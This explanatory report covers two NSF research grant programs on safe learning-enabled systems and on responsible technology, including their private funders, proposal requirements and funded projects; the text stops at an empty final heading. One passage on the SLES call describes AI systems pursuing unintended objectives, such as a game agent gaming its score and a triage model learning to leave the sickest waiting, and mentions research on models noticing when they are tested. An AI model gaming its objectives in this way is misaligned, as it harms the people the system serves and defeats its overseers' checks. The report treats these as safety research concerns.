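# ReDDDoT and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: two NSF research programs co-funded by private foundations

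## The two programs, their funders and the funders' reasons

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened two research grant programs, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) and Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT), in 2023 and 2024 with some money from private philanthropies. SLES paid computer scientists and engineers to look for ways to guarantee that systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars, behave safely. ReDDDoT paid mixed teams, such as an engineer working with a lawyer, a sociologist and a community group, to account for ethical, legal and community concerns in new technologies from the design stage onwards. AI was one of ReDDDoT's three priority areas, along with biotechnology and disaster prevention.

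The private money came from two groups of donors with different concerns. The funders of SLES give to AI safety because they think very capable AI could do catastrophic harm. The funders of ReDDDoT had spent years building a field they call public interest technology, and they speak of social justice, equity and civic life.

### How NSF gives out money

NSF is an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1950. It makes grants to more than 2,000 universities, school systems, businesses and other organisations, and runs no laboratories of its own. It supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. Each year it receives roughly 55,000 proposals and funds about 11,000. These figures come from NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), the document that opened the ReDDDoT program.

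That document is a solicitation, NSF's formal call for proposals, which sets a program's scope, budget, eligibility rules and review criteria. In the merit review that follows, an NSF program officer picks outside experts, usually three to ten for each proposal, to judge it on two standing criteria: whether it could advance knowledge and whether it could benefit society. A solicitation can add other criteria, as those for SLES and ReDDDoT both did. The experts only advise the program officer, who makes a recommendation. A division director acts on it, and a grants officer commits the money. A private philanthropic body that gives NSF money for a program (a partner funder, from here on) therefore joins a process that already has reviewers and decision-makers.

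Most NSF directorates cover a group of disciplines. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) covers computing, and three of its divisions ran SLES. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) has no discipline of its own. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress made TIP responsible for building research partnerships among universities, companies, governments, non-profits and communities, and for finding ways to head off risks to society. TIP led ReDDDoT, and CISE took part in it too, along with four other directorates: biological sciences, geosciences, STEM education, and social, behavioral and economic sciences.

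For ReDDDoT, NSF also cited a mandate from Congress. When the agency announced the awards, Erwin Gianchandani, the head of TIP, said Congress had called on his directorate "to invest in exactly this approach". *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the SLES solicitation, says that safety had become extremely important because AI systems were growing, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. When NSF announced the first SLES grants, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the agency's director, added that he wanted AI researchers to hear that NSF considers safety "paramount".

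| | SLES | ReDDDoT |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation posted | 27 February 2023 | 9 January 2024 |
| Run by | CISE | TIP, with five other directorates |
| Partner funders | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Ford Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, Siegel Family Endowment |
| Planned budget | $20 million, half in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024 | $16 million |
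| Expected awards | about 9 a year, 18 in all | 28 to 36 |
| Average per award, if all went to plan | about $1.1 million | about $440,000 to $570,000 |
| Proposal deadlines | 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024 | 8 and 22 April 2024 |
| Private money on record | $5 million | $4 million |

ReDDDoT's average is lower because it has many small awards, including workshops at no more than $75,000 each. Both programs were very small for NSF, which makes about 11,000 awards a year. Together they were to make at most 54. They overlapped slightly, since the last SLES deadline fell one week after NSF posted the ReDDDoT call.

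### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Good Ventures is the grantmaking body of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, which he co-founded. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends grants, and Good Ventures has long supplied most of the money. This is why the SLES solicitation names both organizations even though there was only one grant. Open Philanthropy reports that it recommended $5 million to NSF for SLES, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the same grant under April 2023.

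NSF had planned to invest $20 million in total, so the grant covered a quarter of the budget and left $15 million to taxpayers. No second grant to NSF for the program has come to light. The donors' share would be higher if they paid more later or if NSF spent less of its own money than planned. The grant was large for the donors but not exceptional. Good Ventures gave away $357.5 million in 493 grants in 2024, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile that draws on tax filings, and the NSF grant was about seven times the average of $725,000.

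Open Philanthropy explained in two sentences that NSF would pass the money on to basic research projects "aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems", and that the grant belonged to its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The focus area is the more informative part, because Open Philanthropy uses it to fund work on the possibility that AI systems much more capable than present ones cause a catastrophe, a concern that goes well beyond driverless cars and power grids. In the same month, Good Ventures recorded a grant of $408,971 in the same focus area to the non-profit AI Safety Support to study situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to notice when people are testing it.

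NSF described the goals it shared with its two partners more neutrally, as "joint goals", and its examples of high-stakes uses were ordinary ones such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Open Philanthropy may well have wanted to draw mainstream computer scientists into a field that had grown up outside NSF, and to benefit from the agency's standing, but it did not give either as a reason.

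### The five partner funders of ReDDDoT

Public interest technology is the study and use of technical expertise to produce public benefits. The Ford Foundation did more than any other ReDDDoT funder to get the field started, and had funded it for several years before NSF opened ReDDDoT. New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* (2024) traces the think tank's program to 2017 and to money from Ford, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former US chief technology officer Todd Park. In 2019 New America, Ford and the Hewlett Foundation launched a network of universities that teach the subject. That year Ford also approved a $50 million budget for grants in the field, which it spent between 2020 and 2022, according to InfluenceWatch's *Catalyst Fund*.

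The Ford Foundation's wealth came originally from the Ford Motor Company, and its endowment is now $16 billion. Its mission is to reduce inequality. Darren Walker, its president at the launch, tied ReDDDoT to that mission in Ford Foundation's *NSF and philanthropic partners announce $16 million in funding*. He wrote of "the danger unaccountable technology poses to social justice" and called the program a covenant between philanthropy and government. Ford's other grants fit his statement. In July 2024 it promised more than $20 million for public interest technology, including money for academic experts on AI and civil rights, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

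The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's money came from the late founder of International Data Group, a publisher of computer magazines and market research. Its president, Vilas Dhar, said in NSF's launch release that the belief behind ReDDDoT, that ethics, law and community values should shape technology, also drives the foundation's work. He spoke of AI, biotechnology and climate technologies that advance equity, sustainability and justice. These technologies roughly match the priority areas NSF had chosen for the year.

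Siegel Family Endowment comes from the fortune of David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma. It explained its reasons at greater length than the other funders. Its president, Katy Knight, complained that technical advances too often arrive without any discussion of their "negative impacts or unrealized potential", and she wanted the program to bring in perspectives that people in technology tend to forget. *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program* adds two practical motives. The endowment hoped that ReDDDoT would open NSF funding to organisations that had never applied for it, and it saw a chance to use a modest private grant to bring in a much larger public one. Its wider giving has similar aims. In the July 2024 announcements, it committed $20 million over three years to public interest technology, half of it for a national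 infrastructure for technology talent and for programs to coordinate the field. It has also paid for a pilot that uses AI to help job seekers find work that matches their skills.

Pivotal Ventures is the company through which Melinda French Gates invests and gives; her wealth originally came from Microsoft. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation belongs to the former chief executive of Google and his wife. NSF's launch release has no statement from either funder. The closest thing to a reason is the purpose of the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund (PIT-I Fund), a pooled fund that all five donors had already set up together. Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology at SFE* describes this purpose as helping the technology field build things that respond "to societal problems and needs", and lists Pivotal Ventures and Schmidt Futures, another of the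 Schmidts' philanthropies, among the contributors. This shared purpose is so broad that it does little to explain why either funder wanted to work with NSF in particular.

Critics infer a political motive. InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website profiling donors and advocacy groups, describes the PIT-I Fund as a channel through which left-of-center donors fund left-of-center organisations that want government to use technology more. The funders' own references to equity and marginalised communities help explain this description, but it is about the fund's grantees in general. In ReDDDoT, the fund's grantee was NSF, whose staff chose the projects.

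### Four million dollars from a shared pool

No figure for any single funder's contribution to ReDDDoT is public. The joint sum is: $4 million from the PIT-I Fund, by Siegel's account.

The pool is an unincorporated project of New Venture Fund, a large non-profit in Washington that acts as its fiscal sponsor, holding the money, signing the contracts and filing the tax returns. Such a project need not publish separate accounts, as InfluenceWatch points out, but its sponsor must publish its own. *NVF 2024 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) lists a grant of exactly $4,000,000 to NSF for "technology and innovation". The entry does not mention ReDDDoT, but the amount, recipient and year all fit. The White House had also announced that Ford, McGovern, Pivotal and Siegel would jointly give $500,000 to a center at Northeastern University and $200,000 to the research institute Data & Society, and both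 sums appear in the same tax return under the same purpose. The $4 million is therefore very probably the ReDDDoT money.

Ford Foundation records show $3 million to New Venture Fund in August 2021 to set up the pool and design its governance. Foundation staff approved another $2,103,000 in April 2024 to keep the pool going until the end of 2025. Ford's contributions alone therefore total $5.1 million, which is more than NSF received. But the pool also made other grants and had running costs, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the money from Ford or any other funder went to NSF.

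It is also unclear whether the $4 million was part of ReDDDoT's $16 million or came on top of it. Siegel wrote that the grant served "to secure $16 million of funding" across NSF's directorates, which suggests $16 million of public money and a total of $20 million. But NSF gave $16 million as the total funding in its solicitation, and in its launch release it announced that sum jointly with its partners. The private share was a fifth on Siegel's wording and a quarter on NSF's. The first round came to more than $18 million, which is between the two totals and doesn't show which is right. Either way, private donors funded about the same share of ReDDDoT as of SLES, though the money came from five donors for ReDDDoT and one couple for SLES.

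NSF wrote in the solicitation that the partners had committed to "annual contributions". New Venture Fund's return covers only 2024, so the $4 million may have been a first instalment or the full contribution.

### Whether all five stayed

NSF announced the ReDDDoT awards on 23 September 2024, according to the date given by the blogger Currier. It credited "leading philanthropic partners including" Ford, McGovern and Siegel, but did not mention Pivotal or the Schmidt fund, which it had named in January. The word "including" means that NSF could have had other partners, and the agency did not announce that any had withdrawn.

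There is fair evidence that Pivotal was still part of the group in September. In July it had joined Ford, McGovern and Siegel in pledging $7 million through 2025 for public interest technology. The White House did not state whether that sum included the ReDDDoT grant, but a donor leaving the group would have been unlikely to commit for another year and a half. The evidence that the Schmidts were still involved is weaker. Their name is absent from both the July pledge and the September announcement, so they may have stepped back from the joint work by the summer.

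In September, NSF's press office may have named only Ford, McGovern and Siegel because they were the partners interested in publicity. They were also the three funders whose leaders had supplied statements for the January launch release. The money doesn't show who stayed, because it came from a pool that all five had paid into, and a donor could have left by September with its contribution already at NSF. Pivotal probably stayed, but it is unknown whether the Schmidt fund did.

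## What the two calls for proposals asked for

NSF asked SLES applicants to state exactly what a safe system would do and to gather evidence that the system did so. It asked ReDDDoT applicants to bring together people who build, govern and live with a technology, and to involve them in shaping it. A team of only computer scientists could have answered the SLES call but would have struggled with the ReDDDoT one.

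### What SLES counted as unsafe

NSF used the term "learning-enabled system" for any system with machine-learning components. The term included general-purpose learned systems that people later adapt to many uses, a description that fits large language models.

NSF wrote that developers of such systems must make sure that "undesirable system behaviors" do not arise. These include obvious failures, such as a wrong prediction or a crash, and silent failures, in which the system seems to be working. For example, a model may assign high confidence to its predictions on "out-of-distribution" inputs, which are unlike the data it learned from. A skin-cancer detector trained only on pictures of adults might give a confident but wrong answer about a child.

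The other silent failure on NSF's list is "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is a central concern of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended. Developers usually train a system on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a program trained to earn points in a boat-racing game may learn to circle forever collecting bonuses and never finish the race. It does this skillfully, and its score gives no sign of the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers use such mismatches to argue that more capable and independent AI systems will conflict with human interests.

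NSF wrote about extreme events and tail risks (rare but very bad outcomes) without making that argument. A roboticist with no view on superhuman AI could apply, as could someone concerned mainly with it.

### Why good test scores were not enough

Developers normally judge a model by its score on a fixed test set, examples they held back during training. NSF objected that this gives "only limited assurance" once a system meets conditions nobody has seen before. It conceded that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible, and proposed instead that researchers systematically generate test data from realistic but suitably pessimistic operating conditions. For instance, a self-driving car's developers might simulate heavy rain, low sun and a dirty camera together.

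Developers cannot list every danger in advance. NSF called the dangers they miss "unknown unknowns" and wanted better ways to watch for them, including after deployment. A monitor might detect that incoming data no longer resemble the training data, or that the system has begun to behave oddly, and hand control to a person. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind SLES, compared the aim to the safety principles of bridges and airplanes. He told Federal News Network that software poses an extra problem when it keeps learning, because it must stay safe "even as it continues to adapt" to new data.

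NSF also wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. Black-box testing shows only which outputs follow which inputs, so it can miss a model that gives right answers for bad reasons and will fail when circumstances change. A researcher who understands how the model reaches its answers may find the fault before any test triggers it, and may be able to repair it by changing the model's internals directly.

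None of these methods was mature. SLES researchers and other specialists met at a workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025) describes the limits of each approach. Formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, works poorly on large models. Statistical guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs. Monitors that check a system while it runs usually have no correct answer to compare its output with. SLES applicants therefore had to develop many of the methods for producing the evidence NSF wanted.

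### What an SLES proposal had to contain

Every project description needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Reviewers used the four sections as criteria, in addition to NSF's standard questions about knowledge and benefit to society.

In the first, *Components*, applicants described the parts of the system and explained why they were appropriate, including why the system used machine learning at all.

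Under *Rationale*, applicants had to state a safety property in plain language, but precisely enough to be treated mathematically with error bounds or tested empirically, and explain why it was critical. The property had to be end-to-end, meaning that it applied to the whole system. For example, a car may brake too late even if its vision model recognises every pedestrian. Applicants could choose the property, and NSF's suggestions included reliability when people make mistakes and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings.

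The *Safety Plan* set out the environmental assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the property should hold. For example, a guarantee for a drone in moderate wind does not cover a storm. Applicants also had to propose at least partly automated or interactive techniques for determining to what extent the system had the property.

Under *Validation*, applicants planned how to check those techniques through simulation, prototypes and integration with a real system, which could be scaled down. The larger grants, called Synergy Projects, required experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

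NSF ruled out projects that applied existing machine learning without attention to safety, and projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures. Making a tumour detector more accurate would not be enough to qualify, even though fewer errors mean less harm. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, interprets this rule as a ban on work with high "capabilities externalities", meaning safety work that also makes AI more powerful. That goes further than NSF's wording, under which a project with its own safety method could still qualify even if the method also improved the model's general abilities.

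Defence against adversaries, such as hackers who alter a model's inputs to fool it, was out of scope too. NSF gave no reason, and the exclusion is odd by the field's standards. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found adversarial attacks among the eight main types of risk that safety researchers study. At the Philadelphia workshop, one of the four working groups dealt with attacks and defences.

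### What ReDDDoT asked for

NSF wanted ethical, legal and social issues considered at every stage of a technology's lifecycle, from the first idea through design and development to deployment and use, because each stage gives developers a chance to involve the people concerned. Early choices, such as which data to collect, are often hard to undo once a product is in use.

NSF listed safety as one of eleven values that could guide this work, alongside equity, fairness, privacy, security, inclusion, accessibility, accountability, transparency, sustainability and attention to cultural context. It did not rank them, and it allowed others. It also did not define harm more closely than "societal and economic harms". Applicants could make the definition part of the project. One of NSF's suggested topics was how people might jointly decide what safety, trust or fairness means in a particular technology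 and put the answer into practice.

Most proposals had to address AI, biotechnology or disasters. In answer to applicants' questions, NSF (2024) said that biotechnology included medical technology, genomics and synthetic biology. The disasters could be natural or human-caused, including climate change. Workshop proposals could cover a wider range of topics, including quantum computing and advanced materials.

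Within these areas applicants could study responsible development, try it out on a specific technology, build tools such as audits, or train students and practitioners. They could deal with design, development or deployment alone, and could work on technologies already in use. NSF expected teams to combine disciplines such as computing, sociology, law and ethics, and to draw on universities, companies, government and non-profits, but said the project's goals should determine how many disciplines and sectors took part. Each partner needed a clear role, and full-scale projects needed a Collaboration Plan of one to three pages on how the partners would work together and keep doing so.

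NSF wanted affected communities to have a larger role than consultation usually gives them. It hoped to empower them, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", to take part from the earliest ideas, and one project it suggested would have the people most affected "drive" a technology's use and assessment. But much of this was encouraged rather than required, with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "could include". NSF changed some of the wording in a later call.

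In addition to NSF's standing criteria, ReDDDoT asked reviewers whether the project addressed a need in responsible technology, whether the team would share its results across disciplines and sectors, and whether the team's expertise and plans for involving stakeholders suited the goals. The standing criteria included a question about how applicants would assess success, but ReDDDoT did not require proof or rigorous testing as SLES did, so a team could win a grant with a good process and without promising any measurable result about the technology.

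The rules on eligibility fit these different aims:

| | SLES | ReDDDoT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could submit a proposal | US universities and colleges; non-profit research and educational organisations | The same, plus companies, community organisations, tribal nations, and innovation or economic development offices of state, local and tribal governments |
| Smaller grants | Foundation Projects: up to $800,000 over three years | Planning grants: up to $300,000 over two years; networks to start a community of practice: up to $500,000 over three to four years; workshops: up to $75,000 |
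| Larger grants | Synergy Projects: up to $1.5 million over four years | Full projects: $750,000 to $1.5 million over three years |
| Limit per researcher | One proposal per deadline, two awards in all | None |

Companies could still help with SLES projects. The sample list of personnel in the solicitation includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation.

### An illustration: a hospital triage model

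A hospital, for example, might want a model that ranks patients arriving in the emergency department by urgency, based on their age, symptoms and vital signs.

The *Components* section of an SLES proposal would describe the model, the sensors and records that supply its data, the screen that shows the ranking, and the nurse who can overrule it. The team would explain why a learned model might do better than the hospital's existing checklist.

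Under *Rationale*, a proposal might promise that at most one critically ill patient in 1,000 waits more than ten minutes for a nurse (P(wait > 10 minutes | critically ill) ≤ 0.001). This is an end-to-end property, because a patient the model ranks correctly could still wait too long if no nurse is free.

The *Safety Plan* would state the assumptions, perhaps that arrivals are at most twice the usual number, that a minimum number of nurses are on duty, and that vital signs are taken within five minutes. It would also include ways to test the promise, and a fixed test set would not be enough. Suppose the hospital has records of 10,000 past patients, of whom 200 were critically ill, and the system handles all 200 correctly in a replay. If the cases are independent, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, fifteen times the promised limit. To support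 the promised limit with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 critical cases without a failure, and even those would show little about a new disease. So the team would simulate flu surges, broken sensors and unusual patients, and build a monitor to flag patients unlike any in the records. Alur and colleagues warn that in medicine every new patient may be unlike the training data.

The team would also look inside the model for unintended objectives. If its developers had trained it to shorten the average wait, it might have learned to put quick, minor cases first and leave the sickest people waiting. For *Validation*, the team could run the system alongside the nurses without letting it affect care, and compare its rankings with what happened to the patients.

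For a ReDDDoT proposal, the hospital and its computer scientists would first find partners, who might include emergency nurses, a health lawyer, a sociologist and local groups that represent disabled patients and patients who speak little English. Before anyone built a model, the partners would discuss whether the department needed one or would gain more from another nurse. During design, they would decide which data the hospital may use and what a fair order of treatment is. Nurses and patients would try out prototypes. For deployment, the partners would settle who answers for mistakes, how a patient can complain and who can switch the system off. The Collaboration Plan would describe how often they meet and what happens when they disagree. The team would also share its findings with other hospitals.

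The SLES team could leave out most of this. It could treat unequal error rates among groups of patients as a safety problem, since NSF left the definition of safety open, but it would not have to consult patients or consider privacy. Protection against a hacker who tampers with the records would be out of scope. The ReDDDoT team could finish without an error bound, so its partners might agree on a humane and lawful system that still missed one heart attack in fifty.

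### Rival or complementary approaches

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have argued for years over whether their concerns compete. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two of the complaints. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about catastrophe takes talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Engineers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. This second complaint applies fairly well to ReDDDoT, whose applicants did not have to turn their values into testable requirements. For SLES, NSF asked for work on systems already in hospitals and courts, so the complaint about distraction fits that program less well. There is also little sign that the programs took money from each other, as different directorates led them, though CISE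 took part in both.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined researchers of the same camp. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. The split is less clean than the 83.1% figure suggests, because just over half of these researchers had papers that matched keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Most of this dependence on a few people is therefore a feature of the co-authorship network as a whole. Co-authorship data also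 don't show whether the two camps read each other's work.

Evidence on public attention counts against the distraction argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether doomsday warnings make people care less about present problems. In three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and UK, concern about present problems stayed high after the warnings, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative in Zurich. But the experiments did not test how funders and researchers divide their limited budgets and working hours.

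Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition of AI safety that would remove much of the conflict. It includes all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe, and they object to defining the field by the methods of safety engineering. Under this definition, much of ReDDDoT's work is safety research, and the SLES requirements cover only part of the field. They also accept that some questions about AI are not about harm. A triage model might harm nobody and still leave patients with no say in a decision about their care. ReDDDoT's concern with community power would therefore remain partly separate from safety, even under this broad definition.

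The triage example makes a stronger case that the approaches are complementary, because each team lacks something the other could supply. The SLES team needs someone to decide that ten minutes and one patient in 1,000 are acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to do so. The ReDDDoT partners can make that decision with the people it affects, but need engineers to check whether the system meets the limits. SLES researchers came to a similar view, though most had backgrounds in control theory, physical systems run by software, or formal methods. Alur and colleagues concluded that moral concerns "should be central to a safety analysis" and that a system can satisfy technical definitions while people still perceive it as unsafe.

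NSF listed SLES in the ReDDDoT solicitation as one of ten opportunities that complemented the program's goals. Both calls cover uses where mistakes can kill people, including medicine. But neither call required applicants to do the work the other asked for, and a hospital that wanted both kinds of project would have had to write two proposals.

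## What was funded, and what happened to it

Most of the SLES projects on record deal with robots, vehicles and other physical machines. Only one or two concern general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The ReDDDoT projects range from flood risk to speech software for people who stutter, and just over half mention AI in their titles. NSF has since archived SLES, and there are no known awards from a second ReDDDoT call.

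### The SLES projects

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than the $10 million and nine awards it had planned for the year. The awards averaged about $1 million, and six of the projects involved two or three institutions. The table sorts the projects by the most prominent method in NSF's short summaries.

| Main method | Projects | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
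| Monitoring and adapting during operation | 5 | Wisconsin–Madison; Princeton; Harvard; Pennsylvania with UC Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Pennsylvania; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Stress testing | 2 | Virginia; Virginia Tech with UC Berkeley |
| Verification | 2 | Nebraska–Lincoln with Augusta; UCLA with Illinois |
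| Interpretability | 0 | |

The categories overlap. The Harvard team, for example, wanted mathematical assurances as well as checks during use.

The Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that continuously watches a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when necessary. The Illinois and South Carolina team wanted machines to adapt to unexpected obstacles while staying inside "guaranteed tubes". In control engineering, a tube is a region around the planned path that the machine provably never leaves. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* describes the older idea behind such work, the forward invariance of safe sets, which means that a system that starts inside a safe set never leaves it. This is much harder to prove for systems with learned components, because engineers have no simple equations for what a vision system will do.

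The Virginia team generates rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then improves the software so that it does not fail the same way again. Virginia Tech and Berkeley stress-test learning systems for power grids. The Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average, which can hide a small chance of disaster. With the whole range, designers can tell the system to avoid actions with a very bad worst case.

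None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although NSF's call for proposals had included methods of inspecting a model's internal logic. Perhaps few interpretability researchers applied, or reviewers preferred other proposals. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so there is no way to tell.

Only the Harvard project is plainly about general-purpose models. Its researchers set out to build checks and fail-safes for generative AI such as ChatGPT. The UCLA and Illinois project is probably about such models too, since it concerns "sequential generation", and language models produce text one piece at a time.

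This is some distance from Open Philanthropy's concern with AI much more capable than present systems. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could be useful in almost any system, but a proof that a car keeps its distance from pedestrians does little for a chatbot, whose safe behaviour is hard to define. According to the workshop report, the need for safety in robotics and control prompted SLES. The workshop's organisers also recognised the gap and invited outside researchers who work on learning theory and on the factual and logical reliability of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses.

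No complete list of the second round, in 2024, has come to light, but three of its projects can be identified. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes one with a team at Georgia Tech. The researchers want to combine model-based systems, which learn how their surroundings respond and plan accordingly, with model-free systems, which learn directly which actions work. They want to use control theory and formal methods to give probabilistic safety guarantees. CPS-VO also lists a Purdue project on testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions, with "whitebox" tests that use knowledge of the software's inner workings. The third award, described in University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, is for robots that help older people stay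 in their homes. It is worth $1,499,417, almost exactly the maximum for a Synergy Project.

All three concern physical machines, but the round as a whole may have been more varied. CPS-VO is an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, so projects on language models would be unlikely to appear there.

### Two ways to guarantee safety

The University of Pennsylvania's own project is called "Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning". Each part of the title refers to a different problem.

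In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A designer who wants a robot to fetch a cup without bumping into anyone has to combine both goals into one number, and a poor choice of reward can produce the unintended objectives that NSF warned about. In specification-guided learning, the designer states the task formally, for example "reach the cup, and always stay half a metre from people", and training is based on that statement.

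The robot must also judge distances from camera images, and it will sometimes be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding such errors. Suppose the team measures the robot's error in n trials and accepts a failure probability of α. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the trials, its error will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 trials and α = 0.05, the team takes the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 centimetres, the robot can add 12 centimetres to its half-metre margin.

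The guarantee may fail when conditions change, such as when a room is darker. It also covers only a single estimate, and a robot makes many. If a robot makes ten independent estimates, each with a 5% chance of a larger error, the chance of at least one such error is about 40%. A useful guarantee for a robot therefore has to cover a whole trip. NSF describes the Pennsylvania team's goal as a learning framework with precise mathematical and empirical guarantees. The GRASP Lab, the university's robotics laboratory, introduced the project to the public by discussing errors made by ChatGPT and similar programs, though the project summary mentions robotics and not chatbots.

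The Nebraska and Augusta researchers assess how safe an existing system is. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* explains that they want both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure. The yes-or-no answer alone can be unhelpful, because a car that could hit a barrier in one situation in a billion and a car that hits it every week would both fail the test "can this car ever hit the barrier?"

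The fuller abstract on FindGrants, a website for grant applicants, describes the method. The researchers first develop probabilistic star temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. One such statement might be P(the car stays at least 1 metre from the barrier for the next 10 seconds) ≥ 0.999. A "star" is a compact mathematical description of a region of possible states, which lets software check the whole region at once instead of point by point. The researchers then build tools to check such statements for a single neural network, and extend them to a system in which several learned components interact. For validation they use F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving cars with a matching simulator. This fits NSF's rule allowing scaled-down test systems.

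Both descriptions date from the projects' planning stage, so they are evidence of what the teams wanted to prove, not of what they achieved.

### The ReDDDoT projects

NSF announced more than $18 million for "44 multidisciplinary, multi-sector teams". There were fewer than 44 teams, because NSF can give each institution on a shared project its own award, and the announcement lists these awards separately.

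| | Awards | Distinct projects | Projects with AI in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grants | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Workshops | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Phase 2 (full projects) | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 37 | 20 |

Three projects account for nine of the 14 Phase 2 awards. Four institutions share one on privacy in AI training data, three share one on the integrity of digital content, and Indiana University and the Mozilla Foundation share one on language technologies. Among the planning grants, New York University and North Central College share a summer institute on AI. At the maximum grant sizes, the 37 projects would cost about $18.7 million, which suggests most teams received close to the maximum.

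AI probably played a larger role than the titles suggest. Indiana and Mozilla's "Inclusive American Language Technologies", for example, doesn't mention AI but may well involve it. But a large part of the program had nothing obvious to do with AI. NSF funded planning on human waste management, phosphorus pollution and new cell technologies for protecting ecosystems, and full projects on flooding and rural power networks.

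NSF had also planned to fund Translational Research Coordination Networks to start communities of practice, but none appears among the 44 awards. NSF gave no reason. It may have received no proposal it thought good enough.

The recipients were less varied than the eligibility rules allowed. Universities and colleges received 38 of the awards, and non-profits such as Data & Society, Mozilla and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center received the other six. No company, tribal nation, or state or local government holds an award, though such organisations may take part as partners. Siegel Family Endowment had hoped ReDDDoT would open NSF funding to newcomers, and the list of recipients is only modest evidence that it did.

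### A project on private data

Columbia, Georgetown, Maryland and Fred Hutchinson share the project "Enabling Participatory Privacy Protections for AI Training Data". According to NSF, the project is about how organisations that build AI for the public benefit should protect the personal data they train it on, given that stronger protection usually makes the model less useful.

One of the techniques it studies is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the results. A method M has this property at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

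P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means better protection. Suppose a legal-aid charity wants to publish how many of its clients face eviction, and the true number is 40. A standard method gives an average error of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published number is off by about 1 on average, but one person's presence can make a given result up to 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, that factor falls to about 1.1, but the average error rises to 10, a quarter of the true number. Training a model uses the data repeatedly, which makes the tradeoff harder.

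Mathematics cannot tell the charity which ε to choose, because the choice weighs the clients' privacy against the value of better information. The team is working on that decision in three ways:

1. It studies public interest technology organisations through ethnographic research, to find out where such choices come up and who makes them.
2. It develops and evaluates ways for the people affected to take part.
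3. It builds software and explanatory tools with which people can assess AI systems that use differential privacy.

This ReDDDoT team asks who should set the terms of a guarantee as exact as those in SLES, though a ReDDDoT project could have done without a precise guarantee.

Maryland's share is $117,451, far below the $750,000 minimum for a full project, which confirms that the four awards fund a single project. The project runs from October 2024 to September 2027. NSF's record of the Maryland award lists no publications.

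### After NSF changed its priorities

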